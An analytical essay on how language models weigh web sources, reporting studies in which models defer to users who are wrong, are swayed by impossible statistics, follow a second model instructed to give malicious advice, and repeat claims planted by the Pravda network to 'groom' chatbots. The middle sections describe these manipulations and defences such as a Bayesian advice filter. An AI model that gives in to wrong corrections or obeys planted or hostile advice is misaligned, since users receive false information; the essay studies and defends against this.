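In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which observer had the better record. They tested thirteen models, and these are the results for four of them on the 300 most closely controlled scenarios.

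| Model | Names the observer with the better record | Effect of exchanging the records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol both almost always identified the more reliable observer. GPT-6 Sol always followed the observer with the better record, but reliability never affected Qwen3.8-27B's choice. Asking the two models about the sources would not have revealed any difference between them.

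A model can often name the better observer without fully understanding the records. When both observers had equally good records, Qwen3.8-27B recognised this at most 3% of the time. But misreading the records does not explain the small effects, because the effects for these four models stayed almost the same when the analysis included only scenarios in which the model had correctly named the better observer in both versions.

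Some models responded more to cues that should not matter, such as the order of the claims. Qwen3.5-27B, an older model, chose a claim 44 percentage points more often when it came last than when it came first, but swapping the observers' records changed that rate by less than one point. Order had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol.

The researchers partly closed the gap without adding evidence. Restating the relevant facts at the end of the text, including each observer's record, raised the effect for Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising these facts by source made no further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below one point throughout. The larger model, at least, had the information from the start but needed prompting to use it.

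### Independent evidence

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models count copies as extra evidence. They first repeated a single report, then had a second messenger pass on the same observation, and finally had the second messenger pass on a separate observation. Only the last step adds evidence, so the first two should not change the model's choices. The table gives the change at each step in percentage points, with a minus sign for a change in the opposite direction.

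| Model | Same report repeated | Second messenger, same observation | Second messenger, separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

GPT-5.4 comes closest to the right pattern, although it had given almost no weight to the observers' records. Repetition alone moved Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol in opposite directions, so some newer models still have the problem that Schuster and colleagues found. Still, all four responded more to a separate observation than to a repeated report, whereas the older models gave a second copy far more weight than a second person.

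How much a model uses a cue also depends on the situation. A separate observation moved GPT-6 Sol by 42 points here, but independence moved it by only 0.7 points in another set of scenarios that also varied the records and the quality of the evidence. GPT-5.4 moved by about 70 points in both tests. A single test therefore can't establish that a model takes independence into account.

The scenarios are also much tidier than the web, because they state how many of an observer's earlier reports were right and which messages come from the same observation. A hotel's web page listing local sights doesn't include a record of its past errors or name the leaflet it was copied from. GPT-6 Sol's perfect score shows that a model can use a source's record when it is given one, but not whether it can find out the record of an unknown page.

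### Impossible statistics

A reader who knows nothing about a source can still check whether its claims make sense. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models do this by showing them impossible statistics. They gave six models a workplace conversation in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party each estimated the same quantity, which was a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. The model then had to give its own estimate.

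The researchers varied how the analyst supported the claim. In some versions, the analyst just stated a number. In others, the analyst described a plausible method, with no statistics, valid statistics or impossible ones. In an impossible case, the analyst might report that 75% of 2,400 customers stayed, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 74.97% to 75.03%. With 2,400 customers, the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require about eight million customers.

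Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as follows:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

The analyst's influence is 0 if the model's estimate matches the others' and 1 if it matches the analyst's. In one trial, the others put retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the analyst's interval as suspiciously narrow and wrote "Something seems off", but its final estimate was 52–55%, an influence of 0.82 to 0.91.

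When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a plausible method made the claim much more influential. Valid statistics increased its influence further, and impossible ones produced about 74% of that further increase. Impossible statistics should have produced no increase, because they are a reason to trust the analyst less. Technical jargon that did not fit the problem had hardly any effect, so the models could distinguish a suitable method from an unsuitable one.

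The models were much better at finding the errors when the researchers showed them only the analyst's claim and asked for a statistical review. All six criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so a more useful measure is how often they identified the specific error. They caught the narrow confidence interval at least 95% of the time. Five of the six caught an implausibly high correlation in the disease example at least 75% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. All six usually missed the advertising error, a *p*-value lower than the study's design allowed.

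A model can't be faulted for missing errors it lacks the knowledge to find, so it matters which errors it could have found. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 illustrate this. The last three columns give the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, which would be 25% if all four counted equally.

| Example | Finds the error in isolation | Share with method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
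|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the retention example, the analyst gained no extra influence by reporting impossible statistics, so Opus 4.5 seems to have made some use of its ability to spot them. In the advertising example, it mostly could not spot the error. The disease example is the best evidence for the gap, because Opus 4.5 nearly always recognised the impossible correlation when reviewing it alone, yet gave the analyst more weight for reporting it. The overall figure of 74% combines these different cases.

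Measurements inside two open-weight models suggest that, when combining sources, the models do not check whether a claim's statistics are possible, rather than noticing the error and then overlooking it. When a model read the claim alone, a simple classifier trained on its internal activity could separate valid from impossible statistics with a score of about 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing. When the same claim appeared among the other messages, the score fell to between 0.52 and 0.56. However, the classifier may have missed a signal that takes a more complicated form.

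Pradhan and Goley then tested whether instructions would help the models spot impossible statistics. A general instruction to think critically had almost no effect. An instruction to verify the statistics made all six models trust both the impossible and the valid ones less. Even with a checklist of the exact errors to look for, no model rejected only the impossible statistics. The researchers conclude that such prompts make models more sceptical in general rather than better at telling impossible statistics from valid ones.

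The strongest models did a little better than that. With the checklist, the influence of impossible statistics on Opus 4.5 fell from 0.67 to 0.28, while that of valid ones fell from 0.68 to 0.50. For GPT-5.4, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26, and that of valid ones from 0.58 to 0.54. Both models separated good statistics from bad more clearly, though they also relied less on some good evidence. But the checklist only helps someone who already knows what kind of error to expect, and it made Qwen 32B rely more on both kinds of statistics.

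The comparison between the two settings has a further weakness. The researchers asked for a review when a source was shown alone but for an estimate in the conversation, so some of the difference may come from the instruction and not from the presence of other sources. The difference still matters for a model that searches the web, because a user who asks when a bridge opened doesn't usually ask for a review of each page's evidence.

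### Motives

Sources may also have something to gain. Wu and colleagues tested whether older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, allow for this. In their first experiment, two players estimated how many more blue than yellow dots a picture contained. The second player then learned the first player's answer, either as advice or by secretly seeing it, and could revise their own. Advice can be misleading, especially when the players are competing, whereas a secretly observed answer is probably sincere. Like people, the models revised their estimates more after seeing the answer secretly.

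In the second experiment, models judged the recommendations for credit cards, houses and medicines that Oktar and colleagues had earlier shown to people. The range of advisers and rewards was the same. The judgements of four leading models that answered without lengthy reasoning correlated with people's at 0.92 to 0.94, and somewhat less strongly with the formula for motivated speech, at 0.79 to 0.91.

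Models trained to reason at length did worse. OpenAI's o1 had a correlation of 0.86 with human judgements, and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.64. When DeepSeek-R1 was advising a user instead of deciding for itself, its judgements had no positive relation to the formula. These were early reasoning models, so the result may be weak evidence about current ones.

The third experiment used 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with brand and product names removed. Three models rated the quality of each product, how trustworthy the channel was and how much it gained from the deal. Wu and colleagues used the formula to calculate the product rating each model should have given, based on its own ratings of the channel and the deal. The correlation between the calculated and actual product ratings was below 0.2 in every test, and sometimes slightly negative.

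The right comparison for this figure is the 0.79–0.91 from the second experiment, since the correlations above 0.9 compared models with people. Even against that range, the drop is very large. One likely reason is that the relevant information gets lost among everything else in a real advertisement, since the formula generally fitted the models' answers better for short segments than for long ones. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but only to between 0.03 and 0.31.

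A low correlation does not prove that the models were misled by the advertisements. They may have judged the products partly by what the speaker said about them, which the formula leaves out. Every channel also had a sponsor, so incentives probably varied less than in the second experiment, which would lower the correlation even for a careful judge. The researchers did not test how closely people's judgements of the same advertisements follow the formula.

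### Resisting error and accepting correction

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on newer models. They first found questions that a model consistently answered correctly and others that it consistently answered incorrectly. A simulated user then disagreed with every answer, so the user was wrong about the first group and right about the second. The shares of right and wrong corrections that the model accepts correspond to *h* and *f*, the two rates that describe a filter.

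Basta and colleagues combine them into a measure from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that defers to the user equally often whether the user is right or wrong scores 0, no matter how often it defers. A receiver who accepts 95% of truths and 80% of falsehoods would score about 0.8.

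Two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave in to a wrong user at most a quarter of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. It would look excellent on a test that measured only how often models accept valid corrections.

When users named a textbook without saying what was in it, five of the seven models became more likely to give way. It also made four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones, even though the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. A model that cannot read the textbook should not give much weight to its title.

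Basta and colleagues also instructed three models to change an answer only if the change survived a fresh check. When the user claimed to be an authority, this instruction cut the share of wrong corrections that Llama 3.3 accepted from 97% to 11%, but it also cut the share of right ones from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna also accepted fewer corrections, right or wrong, and got no better at distinguishing right users from wrong ones. This supports Pradhan and Goley's finding that it is easier to make a model more sceptical than more discerning, although the pressure in this study came from users, not web pages.

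### Having information and using it

People are bad at detecting lies largely because liars give little away, but the models often had the information they needed. They could identify which observer had the better record, rate news sites moderately well and find an impossible confidence interval when asked to look for one. They are therefore inconsistent in an unusual way, as they may judge a source well when asked about it but fail to do so when deciding what to believe.

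Asking a model what it thinks of its sources is a risky way to judge its vigilance. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting claims. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the answers and the choices went in significantly opposite directions.

Under Goldberg's version of anti-reductionism, a hearer may accept testimony only through a process that would have responded to good reasons against it. The history swap tests this condition almost directly, because it changes only the reasons. Qwen3.8-27B fails the test even when it chooses the right answer, since it would have made the same choice if the records had favored the other answer. GPT-6 Sol passes when the text states each observer's record. A model also fails Fricker's requirement that a hearer assess the speaker if it makes the assessment only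 when asked, or makes it and then accepts the claim on whichever page comes last.

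## Which rule a model should follow when it reads the web

Even a model that weighs evidence well needs a rule for pages that come with no evidence about their authors. Suppose a woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a model whether she can also take a herbal sleep remedy. The model finds only one page about the combination, on a site it knows nothing about. The writer claims that a trial with 200 patients found no harmful interaction. The model could check this, for example by searching for the trial in a public register or looking up both products in a drug interaction database.

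### Three rules for one page

Under default trust, the model accepts the claim unless it finds a reason to doubt it. It looks for reasons such as a button for buying the remedy. If it finds none, it tells the woman that she can take both, perhaps with a link to the page. This rule is anti-reductionism with Goldberg's monitoring added.

Under an evidence-first rule, which is closer to local reductionism, the model may use the claim only if it has positive evidence that the site is reliable about drug interactions. The model has none, so it leaves the claim out and tells the woman that it found no reliable information. As a result, she doesn't hear about a trial that her doctor could have looked up.

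Under graduated checking, the model believes the claim provisionally and checks it more thoroughly when a mistake could do more harm. For the opening date of a bridge, one more search might be enough. For the sleep remedy, the model looks for the trial, consults the database and tries to find out whether the site's owner sells the product. If the checks support the claim, it passes the claim on and lists what it checked. Otherwise it tells her that it found the claim on only one unknown site, that it couldn't confirm it, and that she should ask a pharmacist first.

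The stakes depend on the claim as well as the subject. If the page had warned against the combination, the model could have repeated the warning with less checking, because a false warning would probably only have led her to call the pharmacist.

To compare the rules' drawbacks, suppose 700 of 1,000 claims on unknown health sites are true. The acceptance rates below are assumptions, and those for default trust are the same as for the trusting receiver described earlier.

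| Rule | Truths accepted | Falsehoods accepted | Truths missed | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default trust (*h* = 0.95, *f* = 0.80) | 665 | 240 | 35 | 73% |
| Evidence first (*h* = 0.30, *f* = 0.05) | 210 | 15 | 490 | 93% |
| Graduated checking, good checks (*h* = 0.75, *f* = 0.10) | 525 | 30 | 175 | 95% |
| Graduated checking, poor checks (*h* = 0.54, *f* = 0.46) | 378 | 138 | 322 | 73% |

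Default trust misses very few truths but accepts most of the falsehoods. The evidence-first rule does the reverse. Graduated checking looks best only if the checks are good. With checks as weak as people's ability to spot lies, the model's beliefs are no more accurate than under default trust, and it misses nine times as many truths. (A missed truth does cost less under graduated checking, because the user still hears the claim, labelled as unconfirmed.)

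### Pages written for AI readers

The table assumes that authors write the same pages whichever rule the model follows, but some seem to write for AI systems. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 66 per site per day. The articles included at least 207 provably false claims. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be trying to influence chatbots rather than people, a tactic the project called LLM grooming.

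A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit in which ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. They put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked stories to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, in some cases without repeating disinformation. The researchers blame data voids, subjects that so few reliable pages cover that a search finds mostly unreliable ones. They found little evidence of deliberate grooming, though they describe their analysis as small.

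The audits used different questions and tools, so the gap between 33% and 5% doesn't prove that either was wrong. Some of the questions overlapped. An appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, shows that NewsGuard's question about whether Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, produced no references to Pravda sites. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) describes an informal test that put the same question and another of NewsGuard's to ChatGPT and Copilot. Both called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers. By then the stories were well known and fact-checkers had written about them, so the questions may have been easier than when the stories first appeared. All of these tests are from 2025, and current models may do better or worse.

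The dispute matters because the two causes call for different remedies. Reliable publishers could fill data voids, while deliberate flooding calls for better detection of copied pages. But both explanations are bad for default trust. In a data void, a model finds a false claim and nothing that contradicts it, so default trust leads it to accept the claim unless its training contradicts the claim. Both explanations can also be true. Lawfare describes how false stories from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, spread across fringe websites until AI systems picked them up in ordinary searches. The people who planted the stories may have meant them for human readers, but the effect on a model is much the same.

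Authors can also exploit default trust if they learn which signs lower a model's trust in a text. They can remove those signs and add details that raise its trust, such as the plausible methods and impossible statistics in Pradhan and Goley's experiment. For example, someone selling a product would only need to write a paragraph about a trial that never took place.

Suppose someone adds 500 false pages of this kind to the 1,000 claims in the table, and a model under default trust accepts them as readily as it accepts true claims. It then accepts 715 false claims and 665 true ones, so less than half of what it accepts is true. A model using the evidence-first rule does better because the new sites have no record. If it still accepts only 5% of false claims, 84% of what it accepts is true.

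The usual explanations of why people can trust each other are weak here too. Reid thought people need a motive to lie, but a company selling a remedy has one. Michaelian thought lying is hard on the liar, but using a program to copy articles onto 150 websites involves no such difficulty. Sperber's explanation relies on listeners catching liars and damaging their reputations, but the owner of an anonymous site can abandon it and start another. Deceiving a model may also be more profitable than deceiving a person, because a popular model may repeat a false claim to thousands of users.

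An anti-reductionist can reply that a model with this information has a defeater whenever the author might gain from being believed. This fits Fricker's weaker kind of defeater, because a possible motive removes the right to assume that a page is honest, even though it isn't strong evidence that the page is false. Under this version of the rule, the model could still believe a hobbyist about the bridge, but would need evidence before it believed an unknown site about a sleep remedy, a war or a hotel. Default trust would apply only to subjects where nobody has much reason to deceive the model. Burge's principle would protect the model less, because it requires the reasons against belief to be stronger than the entitlement to believe.

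### Advice from someone who may be hostile

How much a model gains by trusting what it reads on the web depends on how often that content is deceptive. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) measured both the gain from trusting honest content and the loss from trusting deceptive content. They gave six frontier models tasks that a real AI agent might do. In a browsing task, the model followed links between copies of real websites to find a virus-free download of a video game. In a shopping task, it looked for the best deal among online listings, which included a real scam. In a coding task, it chose which of four proposed changes would fix a security flaw. The study had only 24 tasks, four of them for browsing.

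Another model, GPT-5, advised the model being tested at every step. GPT-5 had access to the right choice and was instructed either to help or to mislead. The tested model was told only that the suggestion came from an outside adviser.

Without advice, the six models succeeded about 71% of the time on average. Malicious advice lowered this by 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost the least to malicious advice (27.8 points) and DeepSeek V4 Flash the most (48.3). Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points in the browsing task but only 10 in the coding task. Models that did well on a task without advice were not significantly better at resisting malicious advice on that task.

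The models could often tell good advice from bad when asked, but they failed to use that judgement, as they had with observers' records and impossible statistics. Robinson and colleagues had them rate each recommended action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The ratings averaged 0.54 for helpful advice and −0.47 for malicious advice.

The researchers then built a procedure that makes the model use it. For each piece of advice, the model answers three separate queries:

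1. What action does the adviser recommend?
2. How good is that action, on the scale from −1 to 1? The model does not see the adviser's wording when it answers this.
3. What would the model do without any advice?

The procedure keeps a number λ between 0 and 1 for how helpful the adviser seems, starting here from 0.5. If the recommended action has a rating of *v*, the procedure treats (1 + *v*)/2 as the probability of such advice from a helpful adviser and (1 − *v*)/2 as the probability from a malicious one. Bayes' theorem gives a new estimate:

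estimate = λ(1 + *v*) / (λ(1 + *v*) + (1 − λ)(1 − *v*))

The procedure then moves λ part of the way towards that estimate:

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |*v*| × (estimate − λ)

A second number, τ, is the model's usual success rate on the task without advice. If the adviser's recommended action differs from the model's, the procedure follows the adviser only if λ is greater than τ.

The table shows average success rates, calculated from the changes that Robinson and colleagues report. It includes a simpler safeguard, a prompt telling the model that the advice might be manipulative and to follow it only if the model believed it was right.

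| Safeguard | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Bayesian procedure | 67% | 74% |

The procedure recovered most of the points lost to malicious advice, but it also gave up 17.2 of the 19.9 points that helpful advice had added. Robinson and colleagues say it largely keeps the benefit of good advice, but these averages don't support that. With the procedure, the models did about as well as they had without an adviser.

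This follows from the formulas. Starting from 0.5, a single good recommendation raises λ to 0.5 + *v*²/4. If the model's usual success rate is 0.7, the procedure then follows advice that the model disagrees with only if *v* is above about 0.89. The average rating for helpful advice was far below that. In the shopping and coding tasks, the model makes only one choice, so an adviser has no chance to earn more trust. The researchers also note, more generally, that models that already do well have little to gain from advice and a lot to lose.

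These figures also suggest when trust is worth the risk. Let *q* be the share of advisers who are malicious. Trusting every adviser, as the models without a safeguard mostly did, beats ignoring them all if

19.9 × (1 − *q*) > 40.6 × *q*

which is true when *q* is below about 33%. If each failure caused by bad advice does ten times as much harm as each success from good advice is worth, the limit falls to about 5%. Default trust could therefore be sensible for a model choosing a restaurant and reckless for the same model choosing a download, even if the advisers were equally honest in both cases.

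The exact limits are uncertain because there were so few tasks. The adviser also knew the right answer and could tailor its advice to each step, which a web page's author usually can't do.

### Claims that only obscure sources report

The evidence-first rule would have kept most unknown sites in the Pravda network out of a model's answers, but it would also have kept out the hobbyist's blog, which may be the only page whose author checked the town archive for the bridge's opening date. Most discoveries are known to only a few people at first. Patients may describe a drug's side effect on a forum before any health agency notices it, and a local reporter may be the first to write about a polluted well. A model that waits for evidence about the source will miss such reports when they are most useful.

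In a data void, this caution is often right, since the few pages on the subject may all be false. But an evidence-first model can't distinguish an invented story from an early report of a real event. Both appear on sites with no track record, and no other source confirms them, so the model withholds both.

The rule also favours famous sources. A model's evidence about a site usually comes from what other people have written about it, either in the training text or on other pages. People have written a great deal about national newspapers and health agencies and almost nothing about the hobbyist, so a rule that requires evidence can easily end up requiring fame. Fame is a poor substitute, because Dong and colleagues found that a page's importance on the web had almost no relation to its accuracy. Models already tend to prefer government agencies to individuals, and a strict rule would strengthen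 that preference.

An established institution is often the better source, but less so about its own failures. If a nurse posts that an infection is spreading on her ward and the hospital denies it, the hospital probably has better records but more to lose by admitting the problem. Fricker's definition of trustworthiness requires both competence and sincerity, and an institution's reputation may be mostly evidence of competence.

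Fricker's own version of local reductionism is less strict than the rule in the table, because it presumes that people are competent on subjects they seldom get wrong. Under her version, a model could accept an unknown blogger's statement that the bridge near the blogger's house is closed today, but still require evidence for the blogger's claims about drug interactions. The model would then accept many of the true claims that the stricter rule misses.

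Presuming that local sites know about local events also gives dishonest authors a reason to pose as ordinary local people. About 40 of the Pravda sites are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). A model that follows this rule would have to check that the sites really are local.

Whichever version of the rule a developer chooses, the model can reduce the damage by telling the user why it left a claim out. A user who learns that the model only lacks evidence that a site is reliable, and has not found evidence that it is unreliable, can decide to look further.

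### How much checking is enough

Graduated checking avoids a single rule for every page, but a developer still has to decide when a check is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *s* the share of falsehoods that a check would catch, *L* the loss from believing the claim if it is false, and *c* the cost of the check. Leaving aside the truths that a check fails to confirm, the model should check if

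(1 − *p*) × *s* × *L* > *c*

For the sleep remedy, with *p* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.9, a check is worthwhile if a mistake would be more than about four times as bad as the time and effort of checking. If the claim passes a check like the good ones in the table, *p* rises to about 0.95. A second, equally good check is then worthwhile only if a mistake would be more than about 20 times as bad as the time and effort of that check. Higher stakes therefore justify more checking, so a wrong bridge date may justify one more search, while a dangerous drug combination justifies several.

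Checking is also easier for a model than for a person. Michaelian counted effort and rudeness against monitoring, but these objections hardly apply to a model, which can search again in seconds without offending anyone. Extra searches do take time and computing power, and a user who wants a quick answer won't wait for twenty of them, but the case for checking is still stronger for a model than for a person.

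A second check helps as much as the formula implies only if it is independent of the first. A model that looks for confirmation of a planted story may find it on another site in the same network. In the earlier example with 500 planted pages, if the good checks catch 90% of them, as they do with other falsehoods, about 87% of what the model accepts is true. If the planters have also published enough supporting pages for half of their claims to pass, the share falls to 65%. The model needs to look for a different kind of evidence, such as the trial's entry in a register, rather than more pages that make the same claim.

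The model also has to judge the stakes, which depend on things the user may not have mentioned. A question about when a bridge opened might come from a tourist or from an engineer estimating how worn its cables are. A dishonest author may try to make a risky claim look routine.

Telling a model to be careful is also not enough. The warning prompt in the study by Robinson and colleagues made models reject good advice along with bad, and instructions to verify statistics had the same effect in Pradhan and Goley's experiment. A more promising idea is to separate the judgement from the persuasion, as the Bayesian procedure does by rating an action without showing the model the adviser's wording. A model that reads the web could similarly extract the claim about the sleep remedy and investigate it without the rest of the page in its context. Robinson and colleagues did not test this on factual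 claims, so it is unclear how much it would help.

Graduated checking still seems the best of the three rules for a model. A model that follows it can use a hobbyist's blog without treating an unknown health site the same way, and can report a claim without endorsing it. When the model has no good way to check a claim, it should follow the evidence-first rule more closely as the stakes rise, but still tell the user about the unconfirmed claim.

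### What developers tell their models

Developers publish some of the rules they want their models to follow. These rules deal more fully with whether a model should obey instructions from a web page's author, such as one to forward a private email, than with whether it should treat the page's claims as true.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, tells Claude to treat any instructions in "conversational inputs" as information rather than commands. These inputs include search results, documents and the output of software tools. How far Claude should believe them depends on the source. It may rely on a programming tool with a good reputation unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty, but it should be sceptical of what it reads on "low-quality or unreliable websites".

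The rule for tools closely resembles Burge's principle, since under both a faint doubt is not enough to cancel the trust. A local reductionist could also accept the rule, because a well-established tool has a track record. The rule for websites requires Claude to respond to signs of unreliability, which fits default trust with monitoring. But it doesn't settle what Claude should do with a site that has no such signs and no track record, like the one about the sleep remedy. An anti-reductionist would let Claude believe the site, and a reductionist would not.

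OpenAI has a similar document, the *Model Spec* (2025). Its October 2025 edition gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default, and adds that "a random web page should not be trusted at all". The passage is about whether the model should follow instructions it finds. It doesn't forbid the model to believe a web page about the date of a bridge, so it isn't the extreme form of reductionism it sounds like out of context.

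On factual questions, OpenAI asks the model to rely on evidence from reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. It should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". This guidance is closer to the evidence-first rule and shares some of its bias. A claim that only one obscure source reports may have good evidence but no acceptance yet.

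The most detailed rule in OpenAI's document applies graduated checking to instructions. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to its task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state what it assumed. In one example, a user asks about a tax credit, and the model finds a page that offers instant verification to anyone who submits their income and Social Security number through a link. The model should keep searching for a more legitimate source and direct the user to official resources.

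A developer could apply the same scale to claims, letting a model repeat low-risk claims freely but requiring it to investigate dangerous ones. OpenAI has revised the document twice since that edition. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 revision mainly added rules for teenage users. The August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Neither summary mentions a new rule for judging unknown websites.

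Anthropic may have a more specific rule. The constitution lists advice on how to "evaluate and weight search results with differing levels of reliability" among the extra guidelines the company might give Claude. Anthropic may publish some of these guidelines but use others mainly in training, without publishing them widely. A user might therefore be unable to look up what Claude is supposed to do with a page like the one about the sleep remedy.

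## Whether the right to trust a speaker extends to AI output

Suppose the model has weighed its three pages as well as it can and tells the user that the bridge opened in 1931. If a person had told her this, an anti-reductionist would say she had a right to believe it unless she had a reason for doubt. Philosophers defended that right by arguing that human speakers tend to tell the truth, that intelligible statements come from rational beings, that speakers are accountable for what they say, or that telling people things has the function of informing them. The user's right to believe a model depends on whether any of this is also true of models.

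### Truthful speakers

Reid thought that people tell the truth by nature and need a motive to lie. A language model has no such nature, but it learns from text by people who mostly meant what they wrote, and developers then train it to answer correctly. If most of what people write about bridges is true, a model that repeats it will usually be right about them.

However, Reid's argument is mainly about lying, and models give many wrong answers without a motive to deceive. A person who has never heard of a bridge will usually admit that she doesn't know when it opened, but a model may give a plausible year, an error that developers call a hallucination. Even a sincere model could therefore be unreliable on subjects where a sincere person would say they didn't know.

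Reid also thought that nature had matched our readiness to believe other people to their readiness to tell the truth. No such match has had time to develop between people and machines. People usually need some knowledge of a subject to talk about it fluently and in detail, but a model can write just as fluently about things it gets wrong. As Iizuka points out, falsehoods from AI systems may lack the signs that people have learned to notice in one another.

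### A rational source

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, Burge argues that speech and writing indicate thought, that thought indicates a rational source, and that we can rely on rational sources to present the truth. A language model makes the first two steps doubtful, because it can write intelligible sentences whether or not it thinks.

One reply is that the rational source is whoever wrote the text the model uses. This works if the model takes a bridge's date from a page whose author looked it up, but not if it combines the name of one bridge with the date of another, because then nobody ever had the thought that the sentence appears to express.

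Graham explains that, for Burge, people are entitled to a belief if the capacity that produced it is working properly and is reliable in normal conditions, which are roughly the conditions that shaped the capacity. For our capacity to understand speech, these include the conditions in which language evolved and those in which each of us learned to talk. Hearers keep this entitlement in other conditions, even among habitual liars, until they have reason to think that conditions are no longer normal.

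A reader who doesn't suspect that a model wrote a town history would therefore keep her entitlement to believe it. A chatbot user knows that she isn't dealing with a person, and this may be the kind of reason that ends the entitlement. Learning something true about a source can end a person's right to believe it, as when a juror learns that the witness is the defendant's cousin.

An anti-reductionist could answer that using a chatbot is similar enough to ordinary conversation to count as normal. But the two would also have to be similar in how often statements are true, and a user with reason to doubt this needs evidence to remove the doubt. Burge says little about which conditions are normal, so his view may allow other answers. Children who learn to talk partly by talking to AI systems may have different normal conditions from their parents.

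Burge held that people can have a similar right to trust a machine. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their computer checked 1,834 cases, a calculation too long for anyone to follow step by step. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematics now rested partly on experiment, because mathematicians had to assume that the program was reliable.

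Burge disagreed in a 1998 paper on computer proof. A mathematician who remembers proving a step yesterday may rely on it today without first testing her memory. Burge thought she may also rely on a computer that carries out her reasoning, unless she has reason to think it has gone wrong. (He later decided that all knowledge from other people's words depends at least slightly on perceiving those words, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but he still thought that we can trust them without an argument.)

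This doesn't obviously help the user of a language model. Appel and Haken understood every step their program took, and could in principle have said which case it was checking and how. Nobody can do this for most answers from a language model. Philosophers who have applied Burge's argument to AI conclude that a model's bare claim that a theorem is true gives only the kind of evidence that a good track record provides.

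They make an exception if the model writes out a formal proof and a simple, well-understood program checks each step. The reader then has a right to trust the checking program rather than the model, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read and nobody knows how the model found it. The exception doesn't cover claims such as the date a bridge opened, because no such program can check them.

### Someone to answer for the statement

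Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman hold what philosophers call assurance views, which base trust on what a speaker does in telling somebody something. On Moran's view, the speaker gives her word that it is true and takes responsibility for it. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. A thermometer may be more accurate than any person, but it can't give its word, so relying on it is different from believing someone.

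In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a machine can't give its word either, because it can't be morally responsible for what it does. Most people who have considered the matter agree that machines can't be morally responsible. Sparrow and Flenady's own reason is that remorse and punishment make sense only for beings whose feelings we can recognise in their faces and bodies, but their argument works with any other reason for denying that machines are responsible.

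They combine this with the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to commit to defending it if challenged, accepting what follows from it and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave hasn't understood what he said. If machines can't be responsible for commitments, they can't assert anything, and their output is not testimony.

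Sparrow and Flenady think AI output is like the squawk of Brandom's parrot, which is trained to say "That is red" whenever it sees something red. We can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a light sensor. But the parrot has not committed itself to the claim that the thing is coloured, or that it isn't green.

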